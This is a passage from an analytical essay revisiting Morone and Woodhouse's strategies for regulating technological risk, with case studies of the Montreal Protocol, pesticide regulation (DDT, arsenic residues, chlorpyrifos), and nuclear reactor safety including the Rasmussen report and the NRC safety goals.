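They also doubted that other countries would act. A nation that acted alone to restrict CFCs would bear the cost but do little to protect the atmosphere, so they called the necessary international cooperation "improbable". Forty-three nations had signed a treaty on ozone research in 1985 and had agreed to discuss controls in 1987. In September 1987, a year after the book first appeared, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. It is now one of the few treaties that every country has ratified.

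The first cuts were moderate. The parties agreed to reduce the main CFCs to 50 percent of their 1986 level by 1998 and to freeze halons (bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers) in 1992, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Scientists had not settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and some governments still thought the case for deep cuts was unproven. Those governments could agree to a modest start partly because the treaty included a procedure for changing the targets.

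That procedure starts with a scientific review. The parties must have expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years, whether or not there has been a scare. NOAA's timetable for the 2026 scientific assessment shows how much checking this involves. Second drafts were due in January, outside experts were to review them in late April, and a panel met in Geneva in July to go through the executive summary.

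The parties can then use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority that meets certain conditions is enough. The new limit binds every party about six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Parties may also request exemptions for essential uses. A use qualifies if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative. For many years the main example was CFC inhalers for asthma. The parties approve a set quantity for a set period, so users have to show repeatedly that the need remains, whereas EPA's exemption of refrigeration had no end date.

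Two other provisions encouraged countries to join. The Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined, so a country that refused would lose both suppliers and customers. It also gave developing countries ten extra years to make the cuts, and in 1990 the parties added a fund, paid for by richer countries, to help with the costs. Morone and Woodhouse were right about the incentives in 1986, but the negotiators changed those incentives.

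The parties used the procedure almost at once, tightening the limits in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table gives the cuts for developed countries.

| Agreement | Main CFCs | Halons | Methyl chloroform, a solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% by 1998 | Freeze in 1992 | No limit |
| London, 1990 | 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 | 50% by 1995, 100% by 2000 | 30% by 1995, 70% by 2000, 100% by 2005 |
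| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% by 1994, 100% by 1996 | 100% by 1994 | 50% by 1994, 100% by 1996 |

The faster cuts in CFCs and halons were adjustments. Methyl chloroform had not been in the original treaty, so the parties had to add it by amendment in London. At Copenhagen the parties also set limits on HCFCs, the less damaging chemicals that many companies had adopted in place of CFCs.

Halving production could not have stopped CFCs from building up in the atmosphere. Suppose, in round figures, that the atmosphere holds twenty years' worth of current CFC emissions and that 1 percent of the gas breaks down each year. The atmosphere then loses one-fifth of a year's emissions annually. If the world halves its emissions, it still adds two and a half times as much as breaks down, so the total keeps growing. Emissions must fall by 80 percent to stop the increase, and by more than that to reduce the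 total.

The original Montreal cuts would thus have slowed the problem's growth without stopping it. But they were useful as a first step, because they brought governments into a system that those governments tightened twice within about five years, and they signaled to manufacturers that substitutes would have a market.

### Cheating, substitutes and leaks

The most serious known violation came to light in 2018. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, since 2006. But Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or 25 percent, and concluded that somebody was probably making it again. The following year another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and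 Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

The violation might have gone on much longer without air measurements that were independent of government reports. Even with them, it lasted several years before anyone published evidence of it. Researchers never located the source of much of the remaining increase, because large parts of the world are too far from any monitoring station.

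Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, so companies adopted them widely in place of CFCs and HCFCs. But they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties amended the Protocol to cover them. Developed countries must cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 percent by 2045. The WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, has counted 164 ratifications. The 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Kigali shows that the parties could extend the treaty to a harm its founders had not meant it to address, and that a substitute is a new trial with errors of its own. The amendment to correct this error came nearly three decades after the original treaty.

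Some of the Protocol's original assumptions have not been similarly corrected. The parties exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, assuming that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, report that industry's continuing emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, that countries report also differ from the amounts scientists infer from the atmosphere, and the gap is unexplained. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

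Even so, countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, seventy years after developed countries were due to stop making CFCs. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the executive summary of the new assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

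The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of whether the treaty is working. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but in 2026 it was the largest in a decade, peaking at 10.5 million square miles on September 18. Scientists blamed an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold Antarctic air. One of them estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

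Separating the trend from the weather takes decades of measurements, and scientists may soon be collecting fewer. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO has warned that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over. They also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them and adopted no decision. If a factory in one of those regions began making a banned chemical, scientists might see the global total rise, as they did with CFC-11, but be unable to tell where the increase came from.

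## Learning from harm: pesticides

Pesticides do some of their damage in plain view, to bees, crops, birds and factory workers, whereas scientists had to look for damage to the ozone layer because nobody could see or feel it. From the 1870s until 1947, when federal law first required manufacturers to test pesticides before selling them, Americans dealt with pesticide damage almost entirely by trial and error.

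Morone and Woodhouse thought trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they had expected. They still considered learning from experience the least developed of their five strategies, because regulators had mostly waited for errors instead of preparing for them.

### Preparing to learn

Most of their advice on how to prepare comes from nuclear power. An agency needs a way to separate important reports from trivial ones. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut off the emergency cooling water. Operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake eighteen months later. The NRC had received information about the earlier incident, but it was getting thousands of reports a year and overlooked the warning.

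An agency also has to avoid punishing candor. Many people in the nuclear industry believed that proposing a safety improvement for new reactors would only hurt them, because opponents would call existing reactors unsafe and regulators would order expensive changes to those reactors.

Lessons from one plant also have to apply to others. American reactors varied so much that a flaw in one might teach engineers little about the next. Morone and Woodhouse suggested that the ideal might be a single manufacturer selling one standard design to a single customer, which was close to the French system. They did not mention a drawback of standardization, which is that a flaw in the design may affect every copy. After the French operator EDF found cracks in pipes at one plant in late 2021, it had to shut down about a dozen reactors for checks and repairs.

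They admitted that designing a good monitoring system for toxic chemicals would be a major research task. They suggested starting with reliable information on how much companies make of each chemical, what people use it for and who is exposed to it.

### What it took to correct an error

Warnings about pesticides led to prompt corrections when someone noticed the harm, a person able to change the practice had a reason to care, a test resolved the dispute, and farmers had an alternative.

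Bee deaths met all these conditions. Beekeepers noticed the losses soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Orchardists doubted the beekeepers at first but paid attention, because they needed bees to pollinate their trees. Entomologists then enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly followed this advice.

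Warnings about the soil came just as early but had little effect. A few early tests raised concerns, but more reassuring ones got wider publicity, and farmers could see that their harvests had improved. By the 1920s some orchard soils contained more than forty times the natural level of arsenic, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. Rice still grew poorly in parts of the Mississippi Valley when Morone and Woodhouse wrote.

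Arsenic also stayed on fruit. Someone suggested as early as 1887 that repeated small doses might cause chronic illness, and Britain set limits after several publicized incidents in the 1890s. In 1919 Boston's health department began seizing western apples and pears, some with more than twenty times the residue accepted in world commerce. The federal Bureau of Chemistry tried for a decade to educate growers, with little success.

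The threat of losing customers moved the growers to act. In late 1925, after American apples gave a British family arsenic poisoning, British newspapers began a campaign of nearly a thousand cartoons, articles and editorials. The British government threatened to embargo American produce, and the International Apple Shippers Association took steps to limit arsenic on exported fruit. In the United States, the farm lobby was strong in Congress, and Americans continued to eat fruit with more arsenic than Britain allowed.

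A false alarm helped too. In 1925 newspapers wrongly blamed spray residues for an epidemic in southern New Jersey and Philadelphia, and federal inspectors investigating the reports found apples with very high residues. When the growers refused to clean the apples, officials seized and destroyed them, the first time they had done so under the 1906 food law.

DDT, an insecticide developed for the military, went on civilian sale in 1945. It lasts a long time in the environment. That is useful for killing insects, as Resources' *the economics of poisoning* points out, but it also let DDT build up in animals. Biologists at the US Fish and Wildlife Service warned in 1946 that it could kill fish and birds, but few people with power over its use had a reason to care about these animals. Rachel Carson gave them a reason in 1962 with *Silent Spring*, which documented hundreds of incidents in which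 DDT and related insecticides had killed fish and other aquatic animals, sometimes more than a million fish at a time.

Convincing tests came later still. In 1967 the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe compared old and new birds' eggs and found that some birds of prey had begun laying eggs with thinner shells in the late 1940s. American researchers then fed ducks DDE, which DDT breaks down into, and the ducks' eggshells thinned and cracked. The United States banned DDT within a decade of Carson's book, according to Invention & Technology's *The Short-lived Miracle of DDT*. By then farmers could buy other insecticides.

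Insects' growing resistance to pesticides was another warning. Houseflies in Sweden were resistant to DDT by 1946, two years after its introduction there, and by the mid-1970s more than three hundred pest species could withstand at least one pesticide. Farmers had a strong incentive to prevent resistance, and scientists worked out that frequent spraying with persistent chemicals breeds it fastest. This knowledge slowed the problem but didn't end it, perhaps because a farmer who sprays less bears the whole cost of any lost crop but shares the benefit of slower resistance with all his neighbors.

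Corrections came faster when a pesticide made factory workers ill. In 1974 EPA approved leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes despite evidence that it damaged nerves. More than a thousand water buffalo had died in Egypt after farmers there used it in 1971. Workers at the Bayport, Texas, plant that made it developed severe nervous disorders, and EPA withdrew its approval after the press publicized their illness.

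Workers who made the insecticide kepone in Hopewell, Virginia, began to shake soon after their plant opened in 1974. In July 1975 a local doctor sent one man's blood to a federal laboratory, which found kepone in it, and the plant closed within weeks. A small contractor ran the plant for Allied Chemical, although Morone and Woodhouse describe Allied as the owner. Kepone had also polluted the James River, and Virginia restricted fishing there until 1988.

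| Harm | First warning | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee deaths | 1870s | 1890s: farmers wait until after blossom to spray | About 20 years |
| Arsenic on fruit | 1887 | 1926: shippers limit it on exports | About 39 years |
| DDT in wildlife | 1946 | 1972: EPA bans most uses | 26 years |
| Insects resistant to DDT | 1946 | None complete by the mid-1970s | 30 years or more |
| Leptophos | 1971 | 1976: production stops | About 5 years |
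| Kepone | 1974 | 1975: the plant closes | About 1 year |

The delays depend on what counts as a warning. Animal tests had shown kepone to be toxic well before the Hopewell plant opened, and counting from those tests would add more than a decade to the kepone delay. Even so, the shortest delays were for harm that appeared quickly among a few people in one place. The number of victims mattered less, since far more people ate arsenic on their apples than worked with kepone.

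### Making manufacturers report

Since 1972, a pesticide maker has had to tell the EPA if it learns of new evidence that a registered product may cause unreasonable harm. Rules that took effect in 1998 give a company fifteen days to report a human death and let it report less serious incidents in batches.

Reporting can work quickly when the damage is obvious. DuPont began selling Imprelis, a weedkiller for lawns and golf courses, in late 2010. By June 2011 EPA was hearing about dead and dying trees, and in August it ordered DuPont to stop sales. DuPont eventually filed more than 7,000 incident reports. But it had failed to submit field studies on time, and in 2014 it agreed to a penalty of about $1.85 million. In 1995 EPA had fined DowElanco, which made the insecticide chlorpyrifos, $732,000 for not passing on health complaints. Companies that must report harm have a reason not to, and EPA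 often finds out only later.

An agency can also receive many reports without learning how much harm a product has done. By 2021 EPA had received more than 75,000 reports about Seresto, a flea collar for pets, including reports of deaths. The agency couldn't tell how many animals the collar had harmed because it didn't know how many wore it or what else might have made them ill. In 2023 EPA let sales continue but required more detailed reports. The following year its inspector general found that the agency still had not properly determined whether the collars posed an unreasonable risk to pets.

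### The reactor operators' institute

In response to the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other utilities to inspect each plant. The team grades the plant and reports the results confidentially to its managers. INPO also collects reports of mishaps, picks out the important ones and warns other plants about them, a sorting process that had failed before the accident.

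The utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any company's reactor might turn the public against all of them. Political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Confidentiality was meant to encourage candor, and INPO also pressured utility executives by telling them how their plants compared with others.

Reactors did become more reliable. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, since the NRC had also tightened its rules and utilities earned more when their reactors kept running.

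Two failures show INPO's limits. INPO criticized the management of Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Rees concluded that INPO's pressure depended partly on the government's power to punish. Then in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the cooling water. The NRC had warned the industry about this kind of corrosion in 1988, but the plant had not heeded the warning, and neither NRC nor INPO inspectors had caught the damage.

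### Organophosphates after DDT

Morone and Woodhouse concluded that most people appeared to be safer from pesticides than a generation or two earlier. In 1970, residues of DDT and similar chemicals in food came uncomfortably close to the accepted limit. Organophosphates and carbamates, which replaced them, break down much faster. Americans' expected daily intake of malathion, a common organophosphate, was less than 1 percent of its limit.

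This evidence is only as reliable as the limits. Organophosphates block an enzyme that nerves need in both insects and people, and regulators had set limits mainly to prevent that effect. Researchers later looked for other kinds of harm from chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate in use since 1965.

Researchers at Columbia University followed 270 children from African American and Latino families who had detectable chlorpyrifos in their umbilical cord blood. They scanned the children's brains and tested their behavior between the ages of 6 and 14. Children with higher exposure before birth had greater changes in brain structure and did worse on tests of motor speed and planning, according to G4Food's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra unui pesticid utilizat în agricultură*. Finding more harm with more exposure strengthens the evidence that chlorpyrifos caused the harm, but an observational study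 cannot exclude every other cause.

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared 829 people who had Parkinson's disease with 824 who did not. Participants with the highest long-term exposure to chlorpyrifos had more than 2.5 times the risk of the disease. The researchers estimated exposure from where people lived and worked. They could not account for diet or easily separate chlorpyrifos from other chemicals, according to Fox News' *Parkinson's risk increases with exposure to common chemical, study suggests*. In the team's experiments, mice that inhaled chlorpyrifos for eleven weeks developed movement problems and lost about 26 percent of the dopamine-producing neurons in the brain region that Parkinson's damages.

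The human study was possible because California had kept reports of pesticide use since 1974 (Gazeta.ru, *Ученые предупредили о неожиданной опасности популярного пестицида для мозга*, 2026). Morone and Woodhouse wanted records of this kind for toxic chemicals. Incident reports would probably never have revealed the link, since a patient has little reason to connect a tremor with spraying decades earlier.

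Chlorpyrifos may also harm wildlife in ways that standard tests miss. The New Lede's *Long-term exposure to a common pesticide speeds up aging in fish* describes a study in which researchers exposed fish to tiny amounts of it for four months. The fish showed more signs of aging, and those from an already contaminated lake died sooner. Regulators usually test for death within days or for nonlethal harm over months, not for slow death at low doses.

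Morone and Woodhouse were probably right that Americans faced less danger from persistent residues, but they judged the replacement pesticides too early. Malathion's low residues were also no evidence about the risks of chlorpyrifos, or the risks to people who breathed pesticides at home or beside a field.

### The chlorpyrifos dispute

Regulators restricted chlorpyrifos before the Parkinson's study appeared. In 2000 its makers agreed to end most home uses, and in 2007 environmental groups petitioned EPA to end its use on food as well. According to EPA's *Chlorpyrifos*, the agency proposed in 2015 to revoke all its "tolerances", the legal limits on residues in food, without which farmers cannot lawfully use a pesticide on food crops. In 2017 the agency refused the petition, saying that the science on brain development remained unresolved.

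Much of the dispute was about the burden of proof. Federal law allows a tolerance only if EPA is reasonably certain that it will cause no harm, so unresolved science should have counted against chlorpyrifos. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the refusal arbitrary and ordered EPA to revoke the tolerances or change them to levels it could find safe. EPA revoked them all that August. In November 2023 another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, threw out the revocation because EPA had not considered keeping some uses, although in 2020 its staff had identified eleven crops as candidates.

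In its 2020 assessment, the agency had also kept an extra tenfold margin of safety to protect infants and children, as EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Chlorpyrifos* explains. This precaution did not require it to settle the science. With that margin, residues in food alone were not a concern, but combined exposure from food, drinking water and the home exceeded the agency's limits.

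In December 2024 EPA proposed to revoke every tolerance except those for the eleven crops, which include apples, soybeans and wheat. EPA (2024) estimated that this could cut use by 70 percent compared with the past. Those crops accounted for about 55 percent of farm use between 2014 and 2018, according to Agriculture Dive, so dropping the others would by itself cut use by only about 45 percent. The rest of the estimated reduction presumably comes from limits on where and how heavily farmers may spray the eleven crops.

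The European Union banned chlorpyrifos in 2020, and several American states have prohibited it. Martin (2026), in *Chlorpyrifos Parkinson’s Lawsuit Puts Pesticide Exposure Back in Spotlight*, reports that an international agreement to eliminate it, with some exemptions, takes effect on December 16, 2026. The United States has not ratified the underlying treaty, the Stockholm Convention. In November 2026, American farmers could still use chlorpyrifos on the eleven crops in certain states, and the EPA was still reviewing it.

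That review is part of EPA's fifteen-year cycle for all pesticides. About 800 reviews were due by October 1, 2026, but EPA had fully completed few of them, according to National Law Review's *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*. A draft farm bill would extend the deadline to October 2031.

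## How much safety is enough

EPA kept a tenfold margin of safety for chlorpyrifos, but it could have chosen a hundredfold margin or banned the chemical. Regulators can nearly always make a precaution stricter, and each extra degree of strictness costs more. Morone and Woodhouse call this a new dilemma, which regulators created by solving the original one. Regulators had found ways to survive errors they could not foresee, but they had no way to tell how much precaution was enough.

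The question of how much safety is enough came up in most of the book's cases. Congress limited the list of chemicals for priority testing to fifty, but nobody could say why fifty was better than a hundred. Officials worried about the greenhouse effect had to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate before acting. Reactors were the hardest case, because an engineer could always think of one more sequence of failures and one more device to guard against it.

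### Tightening without end

Reactor construction shows what can happen when nobody knows how much safety is enough. In 1974, an Atomic Energy Commission study estimated that plants due to open in the early 1970s took about 3.5 hours of labor per kilowatt of capacity, and that plants due in the early 1980s would take 8.5. Five years later, the Departments of Energy and Labor projected 13 to 18 hours by the mid-1980s. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that meant a rise from 3.5 million hours to at least 13 million.

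Morone and Woodhouse attribute the increase partly to design changes meant to make accidents less likely. The industry complained that many of the changes added nothing to safety, since reactors were already safer than large dams or chemical plants. Regulators replied that nobody could be sure of that.

Later research suggests that regulation explains only part of the growth in costs. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun, Jessika Trancik and colleagues analyzed five decades of American construction costs and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, contributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules accounted for only some of that increase. The exact share is hard to isolate because when a rule changes during construction, crews may have to wait or redo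 their work, and the lost hours look like poor productivity.

### Stopping at zero

In the Delaney Clause of 1958, Congress barred the government from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Morone and Woodhouse consider this clearly too cautious. Chemists were learning to detect substances at parts per billion and even per trillion, and would eventually find traces of something objectionable in virtually every food.

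The clause worked especially badly for pesticides because it could forbid a residue in a processed food even when EPA allowed the same pesticide on the raw crop. In 1988 EPA tried to exempt residues that posed a negligible risk, but in 1992 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Les v. Reilly* that the law allowed no such exception. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a reasonable certainty of no harm, the test that EPA later had to apply to chlorpyrifos.

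The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3. The dye had caused cancer in male rats through a hormonal process that the agency said does not occur in humans.

Regulators have also aimed for risks close to zero. For factory discharges, EPA has aimed at no more than one additional death per million people exposed for a lifetime. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and his son Adam, writing for Econlib, trace this figure to the FDA's search for a number that was practically zero. They note that the average American runs about the same risk of dying every hour. The limit was even stricter than it sounded, because EPA's calculation assumed a person who lived within two hundred meters of the factory for seventy years and spent all day outdoors.

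### The Rasmussen report

Risk analysts offer a different stopping point. They multiply the estimated probability of each possible accident by the harm it would do, add up the results, and judge the technology safe enough if the total is below a fixed limit.

It was hard to decide how much safety was enough for reactors because nobody knew the probability of a severe accident. A 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory study estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. But the agency admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

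In 1972 the AEC began a much larger study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. About sixty people worked on it for three years, using a method now called probabilistic risk assessment:

1. They drew an "event tree" for each initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed.
2. They drew a "fault tree" for each safety system, working backward from its failure to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had records of how often many of these parts failed.
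3. They combined these rates to estimate the probability of each path to a melted core.
4. They calculated the harm for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts. If the two failures are independent, they will happen together once in a million reactor-years. But if whatever breaks the pipe also disables the cooling one time in five, they will happen together once in 50,000 reactor-years, or twenty times as often.

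The table gives the main results from the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called the Rasmussen report.

| Chance per reactor per year | Early deaths | Early illnesses | Later cancer deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (any core melt) | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | Fewer than 1 | 300 | 170 |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 3,000 | 460 |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 14,000 | 860 |
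| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 45,000 | 1,500 |

Morone and Woodhouse mistakenly give 1,500 as the total number of cancer deaths in the worst case. That is the number per year, and the deaths would continue for about thirty years, so the total would be around 45,000. Resources' *A Note on the Rasmussen Report* gives a similar figure, 48,000.

Rasmussen's summary also made the cancers easy to overlook. Its charts showed that a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill a thousand people as a meteor was, but they counted only early deaths. By the study's averages, each year of running a hundred reactors would cause 0.003 early deaths and, over the following decades, about two deaths from cancer. The charts therefore left out more than 99 percent of the expected deaths. The team explained that it had no comparable data on the long-term effects of other kinds of accident. Two deaths a year would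 still be few for an entire industry.

### Challenges from both sides

Critics argued that the estimates were too low. The American Physical Society said that both the likelihood and the effects of a serious accident could be considerably greater, and that low-level radiation alone would add several thousand cancer deaths. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing wrote that the AEC's regulatory staff also found some of the calculations of harm optimistic, although they agreed that the risk was very low.

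Industry studies and one by the American Nuclear Society later concluded that Rasmussen had overestimated the release of radioactive material by as much as a thousand times. Another group from the American Physical Society replied that some accidents might release more than he had estimated.

Later estimates did not settle the matter. In 1982 Sandia National Laboratories calculated that the worst accident at one Pennsylvania reactor could cause 19,000 early deaths, according to a table reproduced by CCNR, a Canadian antinuclear group. Decades later, a draft NRC study put the cancer risk from selected accidents at two plants thousands of times below the agency's safety goal, according to *State of the art analysis of the potential consequences of a nuclear* on the pronuclear blog Atomic Insights. The two results are not directly comparable, because Sandia calculated peak harm and the NRC average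 risk.

In 1977 the NRC asked a group of outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the Rasmussen report. The group could not tell whether the report's probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. Data on many failures were inadequate, and analysts had no good way to estimate the chance that one cause would disable several systems. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the Rasmussen findings might be right but impossible to check.

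Even some of Rasmussen's defenders agreed about the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that his average estimate was probably twelve times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it found that his range of error was too narrow by a factor of thirteen.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the report's summary, and its chairman sent Congress a statement that the agency no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable (Hendrie 1979). Ten weeks later, nearly half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted. By Rasmussen's figures, the chance of a core melt somewhere among American reactors in the four years after his report was at most about 2 percent. One accident cannot refute such an estimate, but this one gave people little reason to trust it.

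### The NRC's safety goals

Several reviews of the accident recommended that the NRC decide how safe a reactor had to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes a plan that the agency's independent safety advisers proposed in 1980, which set limits on risk and a rule for when to stop adding safeguards. Once a reactor met the limits, its owner would add another safeguard only if it cost less than $1 million for each later cancer death it prevented, or $5 million for each early death.

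The NRC proposed its own goals in 1982 and adopted a final version in 1986. They set two limits:

- For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people in the surrounding area, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

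The cancer limit was controversial because the 1982 version applied it to everyone within fifty miles. Morone and Woodhouse report that this would have allowed about three deaths per reactor per year, or 13,500 over thirty years from 150 reactors. The final version measured the risk within ten miles. The agency had compared reactors with other dangers to try to find a limit people would accept. But people living near a reactor have almost no control over their risk, while drivers have some, and the public may tolerate a risk without accepting it.

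Even if everyone accepted the goals, regulators would still have to show that a reactor met them. About five in ten thousand Americans died in accidents each year, so the first limit is one death a year per two million people. If two hundred people live within a mile of a reactor, it may kill on average no more than one of them in ten thousand years. To show from experience, with 95 percent confidence, that fatal accidents are rarer than that, the industry would need about 30,000 reactor-years without one, which would take a hundred reactors three centuries.

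Regulators therefore have to rely on the same kind of analysis that Rasmussen used, and its results can be unstable. The Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee have the same design and owner, yet analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about thirteen times more likely to have an accident. After recalculation, the difference fell to a factor of two (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019).

The NRC acknowledged the problem in 1982 by calling its goals "aiming points" rather than stopping points. Morone and Woodhouse concluded too early that the goals had had no effect on regulation. The final policy was not binding, but the NRC credits it with shaping the guidelines for deciding whether a change to an existing plant is worth making.

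### Spending where the danger is worst

Morone and Woodhouse object to using risk analysis to decide whether a technology is safe enough. Analysts cannot verify the facts they need or use a formula to settle disputes about values. Most people find it offensive to plan for an acceptable number of deaths. Societies usually handle such questions through a long series of compromises.

They also recommend that governments attack the risks that are clearly worse than others, look for ways to avoid a risk, focus research on the uncertainties that matter most to a decision, and prepare to learn from errors.

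To show how uneven safety spending was, they quote estimates of what various measures cost for each life saved:

| Measure | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Cancer screening | $10,000 or more |
| Seat belts | $80,000 |
| Emergency core cooling | $100,000 |
| Reactor containment building | $4 million |
| Limits on benzene at work | $300 million |
| Devices to remove hydrogen from reactors | $3 billion |

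The differences are so large that even big errors in the estimates would not change the order of the extremes. Morone and Woodhouse suggest that Congress authorize spending on all kinds of risk together, so that proposals have to compete. Regulators would then stop tightening the rules for one hazard when the same money could do much more good elsewhere.

If people can avoid a risk, they may not need to argue about how large it is. Some engineers were designing small reactors that would shut themselves down even if their control and cooling systems failed. If these worked, regulators would not have to estimate the probability of every failure. Compromise can have a similar effect, as when the EPA negotiated chemical tests with manufacturers instead of first proving that the tests were necessary.

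Research could also have narrowed the dispute over reactors. After the AEC decided in the 1960s to concentrate on preventing core melts, it largely stopped studying how a melted core would behave. Morone and Woodhouse say this was the question regulators most needed to answer.

The proposal has two weaknesses. If a utility doesn't buy a $3 billion safeguard, the money does not go to cancer screening, because different people pay for the two. The cost table also depends on risk analysis, since calculating how many lives a containment building saves requires an estimate of how often reactors will melt down, the number nobody could verify. At Three Mile Island the operators shut off the emergency cooling and the containment held, but an official who trusted the table might have thought containment a poor bargain compared with emergency cooling.

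### The case for keeping the numbers

The best defense of probabilistic risk assessment is that it can find weak points even when its overall risk estimates are wrong. Rasmussen's team had listed a relief valve sticking open among the possible failures, and had found small leaks more likely to melt a core than the large pipe breaks that regulators focused on. *Resources* complained that the study had apparently missed some aspects of Three Mile Island, especially the hydrogen bubble, but the study had identified the kind of failure that started the trouble.

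The NRC took a similar view in 1979. It disowned the overall estimate but told its staff to use the method to compare accidents and designs when the data were good enough. They were not to base any decision mainly on Rasmussen's probabilities. The NRC says the method now plays a major part in its work, alongside engineering judgment. Morone and Woodhouse accept this use and object only when analysts treat the overall estimate as proof that a reactor is safe.

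Defenders can also argue that regulators cannot avoid judging the total risk, because they accept some level of it whenever they license a reactor. Stating that level as a number at least lets other people challenge their judgment. The NRC's advisers made a related point in 1979, that goals would be a useful yardstick even where engineers had to rely mainly on judgment.

Uncertainty matters less when an estimate is far below the limit. If analysts put a reactor's risk a thousand times below the limit, they could have underestimated it by a factor of a hundred and the reactor would still be safe enough. If they put the risk at half the limit, underestimating it by more than a factor of two would mean the reactor exceeds the limit. But a wide margin protects only against errors in estimating the accidents that analysts have considered, because they can't know how much risk an accident they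 left out would add.

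## When trial and error can and cannot work

Regulators who set a precaution at the wrong level can correct it later, but only if they discover the mistake while a change is still feasible. David Collingridge, whose work on controlling technology fed into intelligent trial and error, argued in 1980 that they are usually too early or too late. Early in a technology's life, people could control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

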